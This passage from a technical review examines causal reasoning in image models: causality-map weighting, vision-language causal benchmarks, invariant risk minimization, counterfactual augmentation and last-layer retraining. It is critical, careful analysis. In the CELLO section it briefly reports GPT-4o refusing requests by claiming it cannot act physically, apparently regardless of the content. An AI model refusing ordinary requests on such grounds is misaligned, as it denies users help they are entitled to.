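P(i | j) = LMₚ(Fᵢ × Fⱼ) / LMₚ(Fⱼ)

Here Fᵢ × Fⱼ is the list of all products of a value from grid i and a value from grid j. The Lehmer mean of this list is always the product of the two separate means, so LMₚ(Fⱼ) cancels. The supposed probability P(i | j) therefore equals LMₚ(Fᵢ), which does not depend on j. In the example, the four products are 0.32, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04. With p = 0, the Lehmer mean is the ordinary average, which is 0.15 for these products. Dividing by 0.3, the average for feature j, gives 0.5, the average for feature i.

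Both formulas therefore rank the features by how active they are in one picture. To turn the ranking into weights, Carloni and Colantonio count how often each feature is a cause, subtract how often it is an effect, and replace negative results with 0. *Causality-Driven One-Shot Learning for Prostate Cancer Grading from MRI* (2023) uses the same rule. With 512 features and no ties, the most active feature gets a weight of 511, the next gets 509, and the less active half get 0. Carloni and Colantonio also tried a version that favours "effects", which reverses the order, and an on-or-off version that replaces every positive weight with 1. The classifier receives both the weighted and the original grids.

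### Do the gains come from causes?

Carloni and Colantonio tested the weights on microscope slides of breast tissue and on MRI scans of the prostate. The table shows the accuracy on new images, averaged over four runs.

| Weights | Breast tissue | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 88.5% | 68.4% |
| Causes, counted | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| Causes, on or off | 91.1% | 70.3% |
| Effects, counted | 90.7% | 70.0% |
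| Effects, on or off | 91.6% | 71.1% |
| Random, counted | 81.6% | 49.6% |
| Random, on or off | 82.2% | 67.2% |

The weighted networks outperformed the standard one on both datasets, but favouring effects helped about as much as favouring causes. Reversing the direction should have removed the gain if it came from knowing the causal direction. The researchers also added the weights to a network that already had an attention module, which learns to emphasise parts of its input. On the breast slides, count-based weights favouring causes lowered this network's accuracy from 89.6% to 84.8%, while those favouring effects raised it to 91.9%. On the prostate scans, the better direction depended on whether the weights were counts or on-or-off values.

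Carloni and Colantonio take the poor results with random weights as a sign that their module computes something significant. But they drew new random weights at every training step, so the classifier's inputs kept changing. A network could do better than that with any consistent weights, causal or not. Giving the classifier a second, unweighted copy of the grids would be more informative, because it would show how much of the gain comes from the larger input.

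The researchers also tried fewer configurations of the standard network. For each weighted version, they combined seven ways of calculating the causality map with six combinations of training settings, and kept the best of the 42 on a validation set. For the standard network, they chose from only six. The extra attempts could account for some of the gain on the breast slides, which was about three percentage points, or roughly ten of the 366 test images.

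In a harder test, the networks had to classify breast slides after seeing one example of each class. The standard network scored 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The on-or-off weights for causes raised this to 0.69, only slightly above the 0.66 for random on-or-off weights. Both of these scores varied widely between tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Carloni and Colantonio compared networks using Grad-CAM maps. On the prostate scans, networks that favoured causes focused more on the prostate gland, while those that favoured effects often focused on the rectum, bladder or muscles. They conclude that using causes gives more faithful results. However, a map that marks the gland, where a doctor would look, is not necessarily faithful to the network. Nor would it show that one feature in the scan causes another. They acknowledge that their method considers features only in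 pairs and so can't exclude confounders.

Researchers continue to build on the idea. *CausalCervixNet* applies a causality map to microscope images of cervical cells, and *Human-aligned Deep Learning* still describes the asymmetries as weak causality signals. *weak causality and causal disposition in images* is Alexiush's published code for a follow-up study with Terziyan and Vitko. The study compared versions of the method on a wide range of image datasets. The Lehmer formula mostly did slightly better than the simpler one, and weighting the features did better than giving the classifier the whole map. These comparisons can help an engineer choose a classifier, but they are weak evidence about causes, because a classifier can also become more accurate by using correlations better.

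## Can vision-language models say what causes what in a scene?

NCC's output "bus causes car" looks wrong to anyone who knows how streets work, and people have written down a lot of this kind of knowledge. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have trained on much of that text, so they might recognise what causes what in a photograph without relying on the shapes of scatterplots. Researchers have tested this by asking models to draw causal graphs of photographs and to say what would happen if something in a scene changed.

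### Arrows between things that touch

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CauSight*, call the drawing task visual causal discovery. A model receives one image, names the entities in it, puts a box around each, and draws an arrow from A to B if removing A would change B's state. If A = 0 means that A is absent, there is an arrow when

P(B | do(A = 0)) ≠ P(B)

In their example, a laptop supports some books, which support a glass. A robot sent to fetch the laptop should therefore secure the glass first.

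To train and test models on this task, the researchers built a dataset called VCG-32K. Fifty trained annotators corrected the boxes in 32,256 photographs from COCO and another collection, Objects365, and then marked the causal relations. They drew an arrow from A to B only if:

1. A was in direct contact with B;
2. A's presence maintained B's current state;
3. removing A would end that state.

They deleted the boxes of things that touched nothing else. The result was 185,321 relations, an average of 5.75 per picture, with labels such as "support" and "carry on".

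Zhang and colleagues, like Lopez-Paz and colleagues, start from causal dispositions, but their arrows can point the other way. When a child rides a tricycle, the arrow runs from tricycle to child because the tricycle holds up the child, whereas in the invented counts used earlier, children caused the presence of tricycles. Zhang and colleagues would also count the wheels as a cause if an annotator boxed them separately, because they hold up the frame. Lopez-Paz and colleagues count wheels as an effect.

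The contact rule also excludes many causes. A feeder gets no arrow to a hummingbird hovering beside it, and a television gets none to the sofa that faces it. A road touches a car, but the arrow between them means that the road holds the car up, not that it is why somebody drove there. VCG-32K therefore mostly describes physical support. This is useful for a robot, but a model could reproduce every arrow and still be unable to answer Lopez-Paz and colleagues' question of why there is a car in the image.

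### How CauSight learned to draw them

CauSight began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small, openly available model. The annotations contain arrows but no reasoning that leads to them, so Zhang and colleagues generated the reasoning with a larger model from the same family:

1. The larger model picks a region of the photograph, lists pairs of entities that might be related and decides which are cause and effect. It repeats this for up to 12 steps.
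2. A tree search explores up to ten continuations at each step and favours those that lead to graphs closer to the annotators'.
3. The researchers keep a reasoning trace only if its graph is better than a one-step answer for the same picture. Of 6,000 traces, 3,631 passed.
4. The small model trains to imitate these traces.
5. In reinforcement learning, the small model produces five answers per picture, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

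The reward combines recall, precision and a check of the output's format. Recall is the share of the annotators' arrows that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's arrows that the annotators also drew. If the annotators drew six arrows and the model draws four, three of them correct, its recall is 50% and its precision is 75%.

The table shows recall on 350 test photographs from each collection, as published in December 2025.

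| Model | COCO | Objects365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.7% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| o3 | 8.6% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.5% | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 19.0% | 11.8% | 15.4% |
| CauSight | 34.2% | 28.1% | 31.2% |

CauSight's precision averaged 45.5%, so more than half of its arrows were wrong by the annotators' standard. Its starting model had an average recall of 3.8%. Training that model only to imitate the traces raised recall to 10.1%, and using only reinforcement learning raised it to 24.5%. CauSight trained only on COCO photographs, so its score on Objects365 shows that its training carries over to another collection. But both collections were annotated under the same rules, and CauSight, unlike the general-purpose models, had been trained to apply those rules on thousands of pictures.

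### A wrong box or a wrong cause?

GPT-5's score of 4% depends on how accurately it locates objects, as well as on how well it understands the causal relations in a photograph. An arrow counts only if the boxes at both ends overlap enough with the annotators' boxes. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels wide, and a model draws one of the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 60 of the 140 pixels they span, or 43%, which is below the 50% threshold. A model that got each box right half the time, independently, would get both right for only a quarter of the arrows.

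Zhang and colleagues tried to separate errors in locating entities from errors in judging causal relations. For the COCO photographs, they calculated the recall each model would have reached if it had perfectly judged the relations between all the entities it located correctly. This ceiling was 9.6% for o3, which scored 8.6%, so most of its low score seems to come from errors in locating entities. GPT-4.1 scored 16.5% against a ceiling of 23.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.7% against 10.3%, so both lost more than o3 did through their causal judgements. CauSight's ceiling was 37.2%.

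This probably doesn't fully separate causal mistakes from failures to locate entities. Models are told to list only causal pairs, so a model that missed the relation between a table and a cup might list neither. If the ceiling includes only listed entities, this causal mistake would look like a failure to locate them. The prompt also doesn't specify a unit for the coordinates, and a model that used a scale of 0 to 1,000 instead of pixels would miss most of the boxes. Giving every model the correct boxes and asking only for the arrows would test causal judgement better.

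### What would happen if someone let go?

Questions in words don't require boxes. In *CELLO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned people's descriptions of photographs into small causal graphs, such as a wall that supports a shelf that supports books. ChatGPT then wrote 14,094 questions from such graphs. Some are about causes, and others are about interventions or counterfactuals, such as whether the books would stay in place if the shelf fell. GPT-4o answered 59% of 1,200 test questions correctly, compared with 38% expected from guessing. A prompt that led it through the entities, the graph and the relevant rules of causal inference raised its accuracy to 70%.

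Chen and colleagues also reworded the questions as unreasonable requests, such as bringing over a shelf that was holding books. The correct answer was always "no". The accuracy of Qwen-VL, an open model, fell from 49% to 4%. GPT-4o did much better, but it typically refused on the grounds that it was a language model and could not interact with the physical world, so it would presumably have refused to bring an empty shelf too.

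More recent models do much better on plain questions of this kind. *CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 800 questions about 100 photographs, a quarter of which ask what would happen after an intervention such as removing or releasing something. A response gets a third of the credit each for identifying the right entities, mechanism and conclusion, in that order, but each part counts only if the earlier ones are right. For example, a response gets no credit for correctly predicting that a frisbee will fall if it names the wrong person as holding it.

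The researchers then made four harder versions of every question. One replaced the objects' names with symbols, another required the coordinates of a relevant object, a third added a false claim about the picture, and the fourth limited the length of the answer. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the 14 models.

| Model | Intervention questions, plain | Intervention questions, harder versions | All questions, coordinates required |
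|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2 | 76.6 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.7 | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5 | 57.5 | 32.3 |

Gao and colleagues interpret the drops as difficulty in using causal structure consistently. But their control suggests another explanation for much of the drop when coordinates were required. When they supplied the correct answer and its rationale along with the picture, Gemini's score rose only to 57.4, and the average for five models was 58.0. A model that scores this badly when given the answer is failing at something other than working out the cause. By contrast, the false claims raised the scores of all 14 models above those for the plain questions. They may have directed attention to the relevant part of the picture or made the answer easier to guess. For example, if the claim is that a man is refusing to touch a frisbee, he is probably holding it.

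GPT-5.1 both wrote the questions and graded the responses. Three human graders checked 280 cases, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority on whether the response was entirely correct in 77.5% of them, so small differences between models' scores mean little. The reviewers also excluded relations that depended on hidden intentions or earlier events, so the benchmark, like VCG-32K, leaves out most of the reasons why a car is on a road.

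In *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, Hoang and Hasan (2026) cover a wider range of causes, including wind and holiday crowds on a beach. They asked models to write a causal chain before answering, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Most of the eight older open models they tested wrote fluent answers but poor chains. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well at both, scoring 8.60 out of 10 for its answers and 8.46 for its chains.

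Hoang and Hasan treat the chains as a measure of faithful reasoning, but CogVLM2, one of the weakest models, wrote ordinary text instead of a chain in 81% of cases, which could be a failure to follow the format. A good chain doesn't prove faithfulness either, because the model's answer may have depended on something else. For example, the chain about the umbrellas could be written without looking at the image of the beach.

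### Does the model need the picture?

Gao and colleagues tested this by removing the pictures. Across five models, the share of correct conclusions on the plain questions, ignoring entities and mechanisms, fell from 84% with the pictures to 56% with only the question. They also removed the pictures from the version that replaced the objects' names with symbols such as "Node_C".

| Model | Correct conclusions, with picture | Correct conclusions, without | Score with symbols, with picture | Score with symbols, without |
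|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 65% | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 70% | 75 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 51% | 48 | 58 |
| Average of five models | 84% | 56% | 58 | 55 |

When the questions used symbols, the picture added only about four points on average, and Gemini did better without it. Without the picture, models may have earned some of their points by repeating the symbols in the question. Still, a score on these questions is not a reliable measure of what a model inferred from the picture.

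General knowledge can also be enough to answer a question that seems to be about a picture. In *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) paired photographs with two captions, one stating that rain caused a woman to hold an umbrella and the other that her umbrella caused the rain. People chose correctly at least 98% of the time. The models, most of them small or older, scored between 42% and 58%, when guessing would give 50%. Weng and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of causal language in training captions, since only 0.01% of the COCO examples they examined stated a cause explicitly. The low scores show that these models handle causal sentences badly. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could infer a cause from an image, because knowing that umbrellas don't cause rain is enough to choose the right caption.

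A model can reasonably use general knowledge, just as a person relies on knowing about gravity to predict that the glass on the books will fall. But it has to get the particulars from the picture, such as whether the books are resting on the laptop or beside it. In one example from *PhysicsMind* (2026), several models gave the correct rule that a hanging object turns until its centre of mass is below the pivot, but predicted the wrong direction because they misidentified where the mass was in the image.

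Pictures that contradict expectations make such failures easier to detect. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models counted the parts of things correctly in 91.6% of ordinary pictures, but in only 49.5% of pictures with an altered number of parts. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) contains 452 edited versions of 175 photographs, each with one essential part removed, such as a bicycle's front wheel. The nine models tested often reported the missing part as visible, and all nine failed on 73 of the pictures. These are tests of perception, but a model that reports a missing wheel as present will also be wrong about what would happen if somebody tried to ride the bicycle.

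Grading a model's explanation as well as its answer can catch right answers that come with wrong reasons. In *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs*, Pratama, Han and Ding (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 76.3% of their questions correctly but scored only 0.458 out of 1 for identifying the relevant attributes. Adding causal graphs to the prompt raised the attribute score to 0.488 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.8%. In *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had experts draw a causal graph for each of 3,062 questions about images and videos, then measured how many of the graph's arrows appeared in the model's explanation. With either approach, a model might still give a good reason that played no part in its answer.

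Changing the picture would be a more conclusive test. Researchers could show a model one picture with the books on the laptop and another with the same books beside it, and ask each time whether the books would fall if someone took the laptop away. A model that relied only on what usually happens would give the same answer both times, and one of those answers would be wrong.

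## Can training make a classifier rely on the object and not its surroundings?

Image classifiers can also go wrong by relying on the surroundings in which an object usually appears. In the opening example of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can do well in training by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then be wrong about a cow on a beach. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the training objective, editing the training pictures, and retraining part of a finished network.

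### Links that hold in every environment

An environment is a setting with its own correlations, such as one hospital, country or camera site. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, so it may well be different again in a third. The link between cows and cow shape should be the same everywhere. A feature whose link to the label is the same in every environment is therefore more likely to predict well in a new one than a feature whose link varies, even if the second feature predicts better in the training data.

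Researchers often shuffle their data, which discards information about the environment each picture came from. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, derives from an older collection that kept different groups of writers apart. MNIST's makers mixed the writers so that the training and test pictures would be alike. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead keeps the environments separate and looks for features that work the same way in all of them.

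Write Φ for the part of the network that turns a picture into features, w for the classifier that turns features into an answer, and Rᵉ for the average error in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

on the condition that, for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ would have a lower error there than w. If Φ passes on the grass, the best classifier for the second country gives grass more weight than the best one for the first. No single w is then best in both, so Φ has to leave the grass out.

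Checking this condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment at each step of training. The practical version uses a penalty instead:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w · Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the final score, and w is a number that multiplies it. If slightly larger or smaller scores would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative is not 0 and the penalty applies. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

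### A cause, an effect and two environments

The paper illustrates the idea with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The task is to predict Y from a weighted sum of X₁ and X₂, using data from one environment where σ² is 10 and another where it is 20. When X₂ is used alone, its best weight is σ²/(σ² + ½). When both variables are used, the best weights are 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. The last row of the table adds a new environment where σ² is 0.1.

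| σ² | Weight on X₁ alone | Weight on X₂ alone | Weights on X₁ and X₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.09 and 0.91 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.91 and 0.09 |

The weight on X₁ stays constant only when X₁ is used alone. A model trained in the ordinary way would still rely mainly on X₂, because X₂ is a close copy of Y in both training environments. Where σ² is 10, using both variables gives an average squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for X₁ alone. In the new environment, the same weights give an error of 0.83, compared with 0.1 for X₁ alone. Setting X₂ to a million would raise the prediction to about 909,000 without changing Y.

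### Coloured digits

The paper tests IRM on pictures with a dataset called Coloured MNIST, which it builds from the handwritten digits in three steps:

1. give digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other;
2. switch the label with probability 25%;
3. colour the digit red or green to match its label, but use the wrong colour with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

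The digit's shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
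| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost about 17 points of accuracy in the training environments and gained 50 in the test environment. The network trained on grey digits did even better, but only because somebody knew that colour was the problem and removed it. IRM instead used differences between the two training environments to reduce the network's reliance on colour.

In Coloured MNIST, the label comes from the digit and the colour comes from the label, so the digit is both the stable feature and a cause of the label. The experiment therefore can't show whether IRM finds causes or only stable predictors.

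### Stable predictors need not be causes

*Invariant Risk Minimization* describes invariance as "the main feature of causation" and states that a predictor is invariant across all environments only if it relies solely on the direct causes of Y. But "all environments" includes every possible intervention on the other variables, such as setting X₂ to a million. Real photographs come from far fewer environments, and some effects of Y are stable in all of them.

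Suppose a photographer takes 100 pictures of tricycles and 100 of pushchairs in each of two towns. In the first town, children ride on the pavement, and 80 of the tricycles and 50 of the pushchairs are on a pavement. In the second, children ride in the park, and 20 of the tricycles and 50 of the pushchairs are on a pavement.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pavement pictures that show a tricycle | 62% | 29% |
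| Share of pictures with three wheels and pedals that show a tricycle | 100% | 100% |

An invariant classifier would rely on the wheels and pedals, not the pavement. Most users want this, although the pavement, unlike the wheels, is a cause of the tricycle's presence. Training for invariance can therefore make a classifier better at detecting tricycles but less useful for explaining why the tricycle is in the picture.

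The paper also cites the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, as a relation that holds under all experimental conditions, although it is hard to say which quantity causes which. It uses the law to argue for studying invariance instead of causal graphs. The example also shows that we can know a relation is invariant without knowing which quantity is the cause and which is the effect.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, don't require invariant features to be causes either. In their model, the label causes both the invariant features and the unstable ones. They note that the invariant features could equally cause the label, because the data would look the same. They also avoid calling the unstable features "spurious", since the label causes them and the link is therefore not accidental.

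### Ordinary training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Lopez-Paz had worked on both IRM and the 2017 photo experiment. The paper's test program, DomainBed, trains a network on all but one environment and measures its accuracy on the one left out. The full comparison involved 45,900 networks.

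Researchers have to choose each method's settings, such as IRM's λ, without seeing the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing them, but they do not consider the third a valid way to compare methods because it uses images from the test environment.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Coloured MNIST, ordinary | Coloured MNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
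|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Pictures from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The Coloured MNIST figures are averages over all three environments, each used once as the test. IRM has a large advantage only when researchers use the test environment to choose the settings. Even then, its small average lead across all seven datasets comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six, it averages about 69%, compared with 71% for ordinary training. None of the eight specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however the researchers chose the settings.

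However, most of these datasets don't pose the problem IRM was designed for. Some test whether a network can recognise sketches or cartoons after training on other styles of picture, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question why anyone should expect this to work. The environments differ in how the pictures look, but probably not in how a picture relates to its label.

The photographs from wildlife cameras are a fairer test, because each camera has its own background. With the first way of choosing settings, IRM scored 47.9% on these photographs and ordinary training scored 47.2%, a difference within the margin of error. With the other two, IRM scored about two points lower than ordinary training.

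### How many environments would it take?

Two training environments were enough for Coloured MNIST, where colour is the only misleading feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues show why this result doesn't extend to more complex images.

Suppose cows tend to appear with both grass and blue sky. In the first country, pictures of cows average 2 for grass and 1 for sky, and pictures of camels average −2 and −1. In the second country, the averages are 1 and 2 for cows and −1 and −2 for camels. Individual scores scatter around these averages by the same amount everywhere. The links between cows and each feature vary between the countries, but the sum of the two scores averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. IRM would therefore accept the sum as invariant, although it consists entirely of background. A third country where cows average 1 for both grass and sky would expose the problem, because the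 sum would average only 2 there.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for pictures that depend linearly on their features. If there are more environments than background features, IRM finds the intended classifier, apart from some degenerate cases. Otherwise, the lowest-error classifier that meets IRM's condition uses the background. A classifier that uses only the background can even have a lower training error than the intended one. These results assume unlimited data from each environment, so taking more photographs in the same places would not help. A street scene could easily have hundreds of background features, and hardly any collection has hundreds of distinct environments.

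Their result for non-linear networks is more pessimistic. They construct a classifier that behaves as intended on nearly all the training data, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary classifier on almost every input. If the link between background and label reverses there, its accuracy can fall almost to 0. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a classifier, only that one exists, but IRM's objective does little to prevent training from finding it.

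### Training on edited photographs

When there are too few environments, researchers can create new ones by editing pictures. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, start from boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects, and add two kinds of picture to the training set:

- pictures with the object covered up, which train the network not to give the original label;
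- pictures with the object left in place and the background changed, which keep the original label.

For the first kind, they covered a rectangle around the object, because a hole in the object's shape would reveal what the object is. They also tried penalising the network during training when its gradient was large outside the object.

One test uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Another test uses nine broad classes of ImageNet pictures. The table compares ordinary training with training that combines both kinds of edit with the penalty.

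| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Edits and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, matching backgrounds | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Waterbirds, swapped backgrounds | 76.1% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet classes, original pictures | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet classes, background from another class | 47.5% | 55.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the edits. Without the penalty, training on them gives 89.6% accuracy on the swapped Waterbirds and 54.2% on the swapped ImageNet backgrounds. The quality of the edits also matters. Covering objects with a generated background raised accuracy on the swapped ImageNet pictures to 50.0%, but covering them with repeated tiles of the real background lowered it to 45.9%.

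The gains were smaller on real photographs from wildlife cameras. Ordinary training scored 70.2 at new locations, on a measure where guessing scores 50. Edits raised this to 72.3, and the best combination with the penalty reached 74.0.

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* does not need bounding boxes. It uses BigGAN, an image generator that takes a class label and random numbers. Shifting the generator's internal values in a given direction changes the viewpoint or background in much the same way for every class. The paper chooses these shifts at random, independently of the class, so that the background is no longer correlated with the object.

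The test used ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and from unusual angles. A large network trained with standard and additional image transformations got 37.4% right. Adding generated pictures without the random pushes lowered this to 36.4%, while the paper's full method raised it to 39.4%. The pushes seem to help, but the gain is modest, and a much simpler method that blends pairs of training pictures reached 38.6%. The paper's network still scored about 80% on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

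The same method made the networks better at classifying images with blur, noise and similar damage. The large network's error score on these images fell from 69.3 to 61.7, on a scale where an older network scores 100. The paper presents this as support for causal learning, but a network can become less sensitive to noise without relying less on the background.

*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) composes each picture from separate parts, such as shape and background, and chooses a class for each part independently. A picture might then show one animal's shape against another's usual background. A classifier that has to name the shape can't use the background, because the background no longer predicts the shape.

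All these methods require someone to know what to keep and what to change. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) points out that computing the right counterfactual requires the complete structural causal model, and describes a case with text reviews in which adding counterfactual examples does not produce a robust classifier. For images, a box around the object can substitute for that model when the misleading feature is the background, but not when it is a property of the object itself, such as its colour. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits would then work only if the user already knew the property.

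### Retraining only the last layer

A network that classifies images by their background may still have learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its matching background. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the worst accuracy was 94.0%, almost as high as the 95.5% for a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could evidently tell the birds apart but gave the background too much weight.

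For example, suppose the bird feature is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is 1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer computes the bird feature plus twice the background feature, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Changing the background weight from 2 to 0 corrects the mistake without changing either feature. Real networks seem to work roughly like this on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole picture is close to the sum of separate scores for the bird and the background.

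Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. train a network in the ordinary way on all the data;
2. collect a small set of pictures in which every combination of label and misleading feature is equally common;
3. discard the last layer and train a new one on this balanced set, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

They also tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up only 1% of the pictures.

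| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair in CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Retraining the last layer works about as well as Group DRO, a method that trains the entire network with extra weight on the groups it does worst on. Last-layer retraining needs much less compute and takes minutes even for a large ImageNet network.

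Retraining only the last layer can use only features that the network has already learned. In one experiment, each training picture had a simple digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the digit always matched the label. The researchers could not use the network's features to tell cars from trucks with high accuracy. In a test using pictures with conflicting shape and texture, retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network raised the share it classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on pictures with altered textures gave 81.4%.

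The method also requires a balanced set, so someone must already know that the background is misleading and label it. Delzer and Bender tested using a program to find these group labels automatically. The results of one correction method they compared changed by more than ten percentage points in some cases. On an artificial dataset of squares, retraining the last layer raised average accuracy across the groups only from 51.1% to 52.1%. CFKD, a method that needs no group labels, reached 94.5%.

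### Do heat maps show that the right features were learned?

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* presents Grad-CAM maps that highlight a hand or a chair for an ordinary network, and the broom or lamp for the paper's network. It concludes that its network is often correct "for the right reasons". However, the maps cover only a few selected pictures, and Grad-CAM can highlight regions that cannot affect the network's answer. The gain on ObjectNet is better evidence because it depends on how the network performs when the surroundings change.

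Chang and colleagues also say that their method gives better explanations because its heat maps focus more on the object. To their credit, they measured whether this focus goes with better accuracy. They scored each map by how well it ranked the object's pixels above the background's, with 100 as a perfect score. These are the results for Waterbirds with swapped backgrounds:

| Training | Heat map's focus on the bird | Accuracy |
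|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8 | 76.1% |
| Object covered by a generated background | 48.4 | 85.6% |
| Background replaced by random noise | 50.6 | 80.7% |
| Both edits and the penalty | 50.2 | 90.6% |
| Strong penalty alone | 57.7 | 72.4% |

The network with the best-looking attribution maps was the least accurate of the five. Covering the object raised accuracy by more than nine points but barely changed the maps. Across all the trained networks, focus on the object explained 40% of the variation in accuracy on the ImageNet classes with misleading backgrounds, 16% on images from new wildlife cameras and 8% on the swapped Waterbirds images.

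The penalty acts on gradients, so a network could presumably satisfy it by making its score level off around each training picture, and still give a different answer when the whole background changes. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) likewise found that training with expert-drawn masks could improve accuracy on new data, but the improvement did not closely match how far the maps had moved towards the features the experts had marked.

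In a more direct test, Chang and colleagues also replaced the background of each ImageNet picture with one from another class and measured how much the probability of that other class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points for the ordinary network and 6.8 for the combined method, so the background still affected the combined method's answers, but by about a third less.

### What a corrected network still contains

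Retraining the last layer does not remove the features that respond to the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined these features using photographs of skin in which coloured patches appeared beside almost half of the harmless moles and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron just before the last layer, they drew a Grad-CAM map and measured the share of the highlighted region that fell on the patch. They call the average share the neuron's spurious score.

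| | Worst-group accuracy | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 network | 37% | 0.40 |
| Last layer retrained | 71% | 0.39 |
| Connections removed throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

The worst group consists of images in which the researchers had inserted a patch beside a malignant mole. Each correction nearly doubled accuracy on this group, but only removing connections lowered the spurious score. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining the last layer changes how neurons combine but does not eliminate the spurious correlation.

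The scores alone don't establish this. The new layer could use one neuron's response to the patch to cancel another's, so that its answer doesn't depend on the patch. The best wolf classifier used the grey wall in the same way, to cancel the effect of the light. The spurious score also inherits the weaknesses of Grad-CAM, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that their technique has limits.

Another table in the paper gives stronger support for its conclusion. Before any correction, the network recognised 57% of malignant moles without a patch and 37% of those with one, a gap of 20 points. After simple retraining of the last layer on balanced groups, it recognised 75% and 51%, a gap of 24 points. Accuracy on harmless moles without a patch fell from 92% to 81%. The network had apparently become more likely to answer "malignant", while the patch still affected its answers about as much as before.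 Worst-group accuracy can therefore improve even if the network relies on the misleading feature as much as before.

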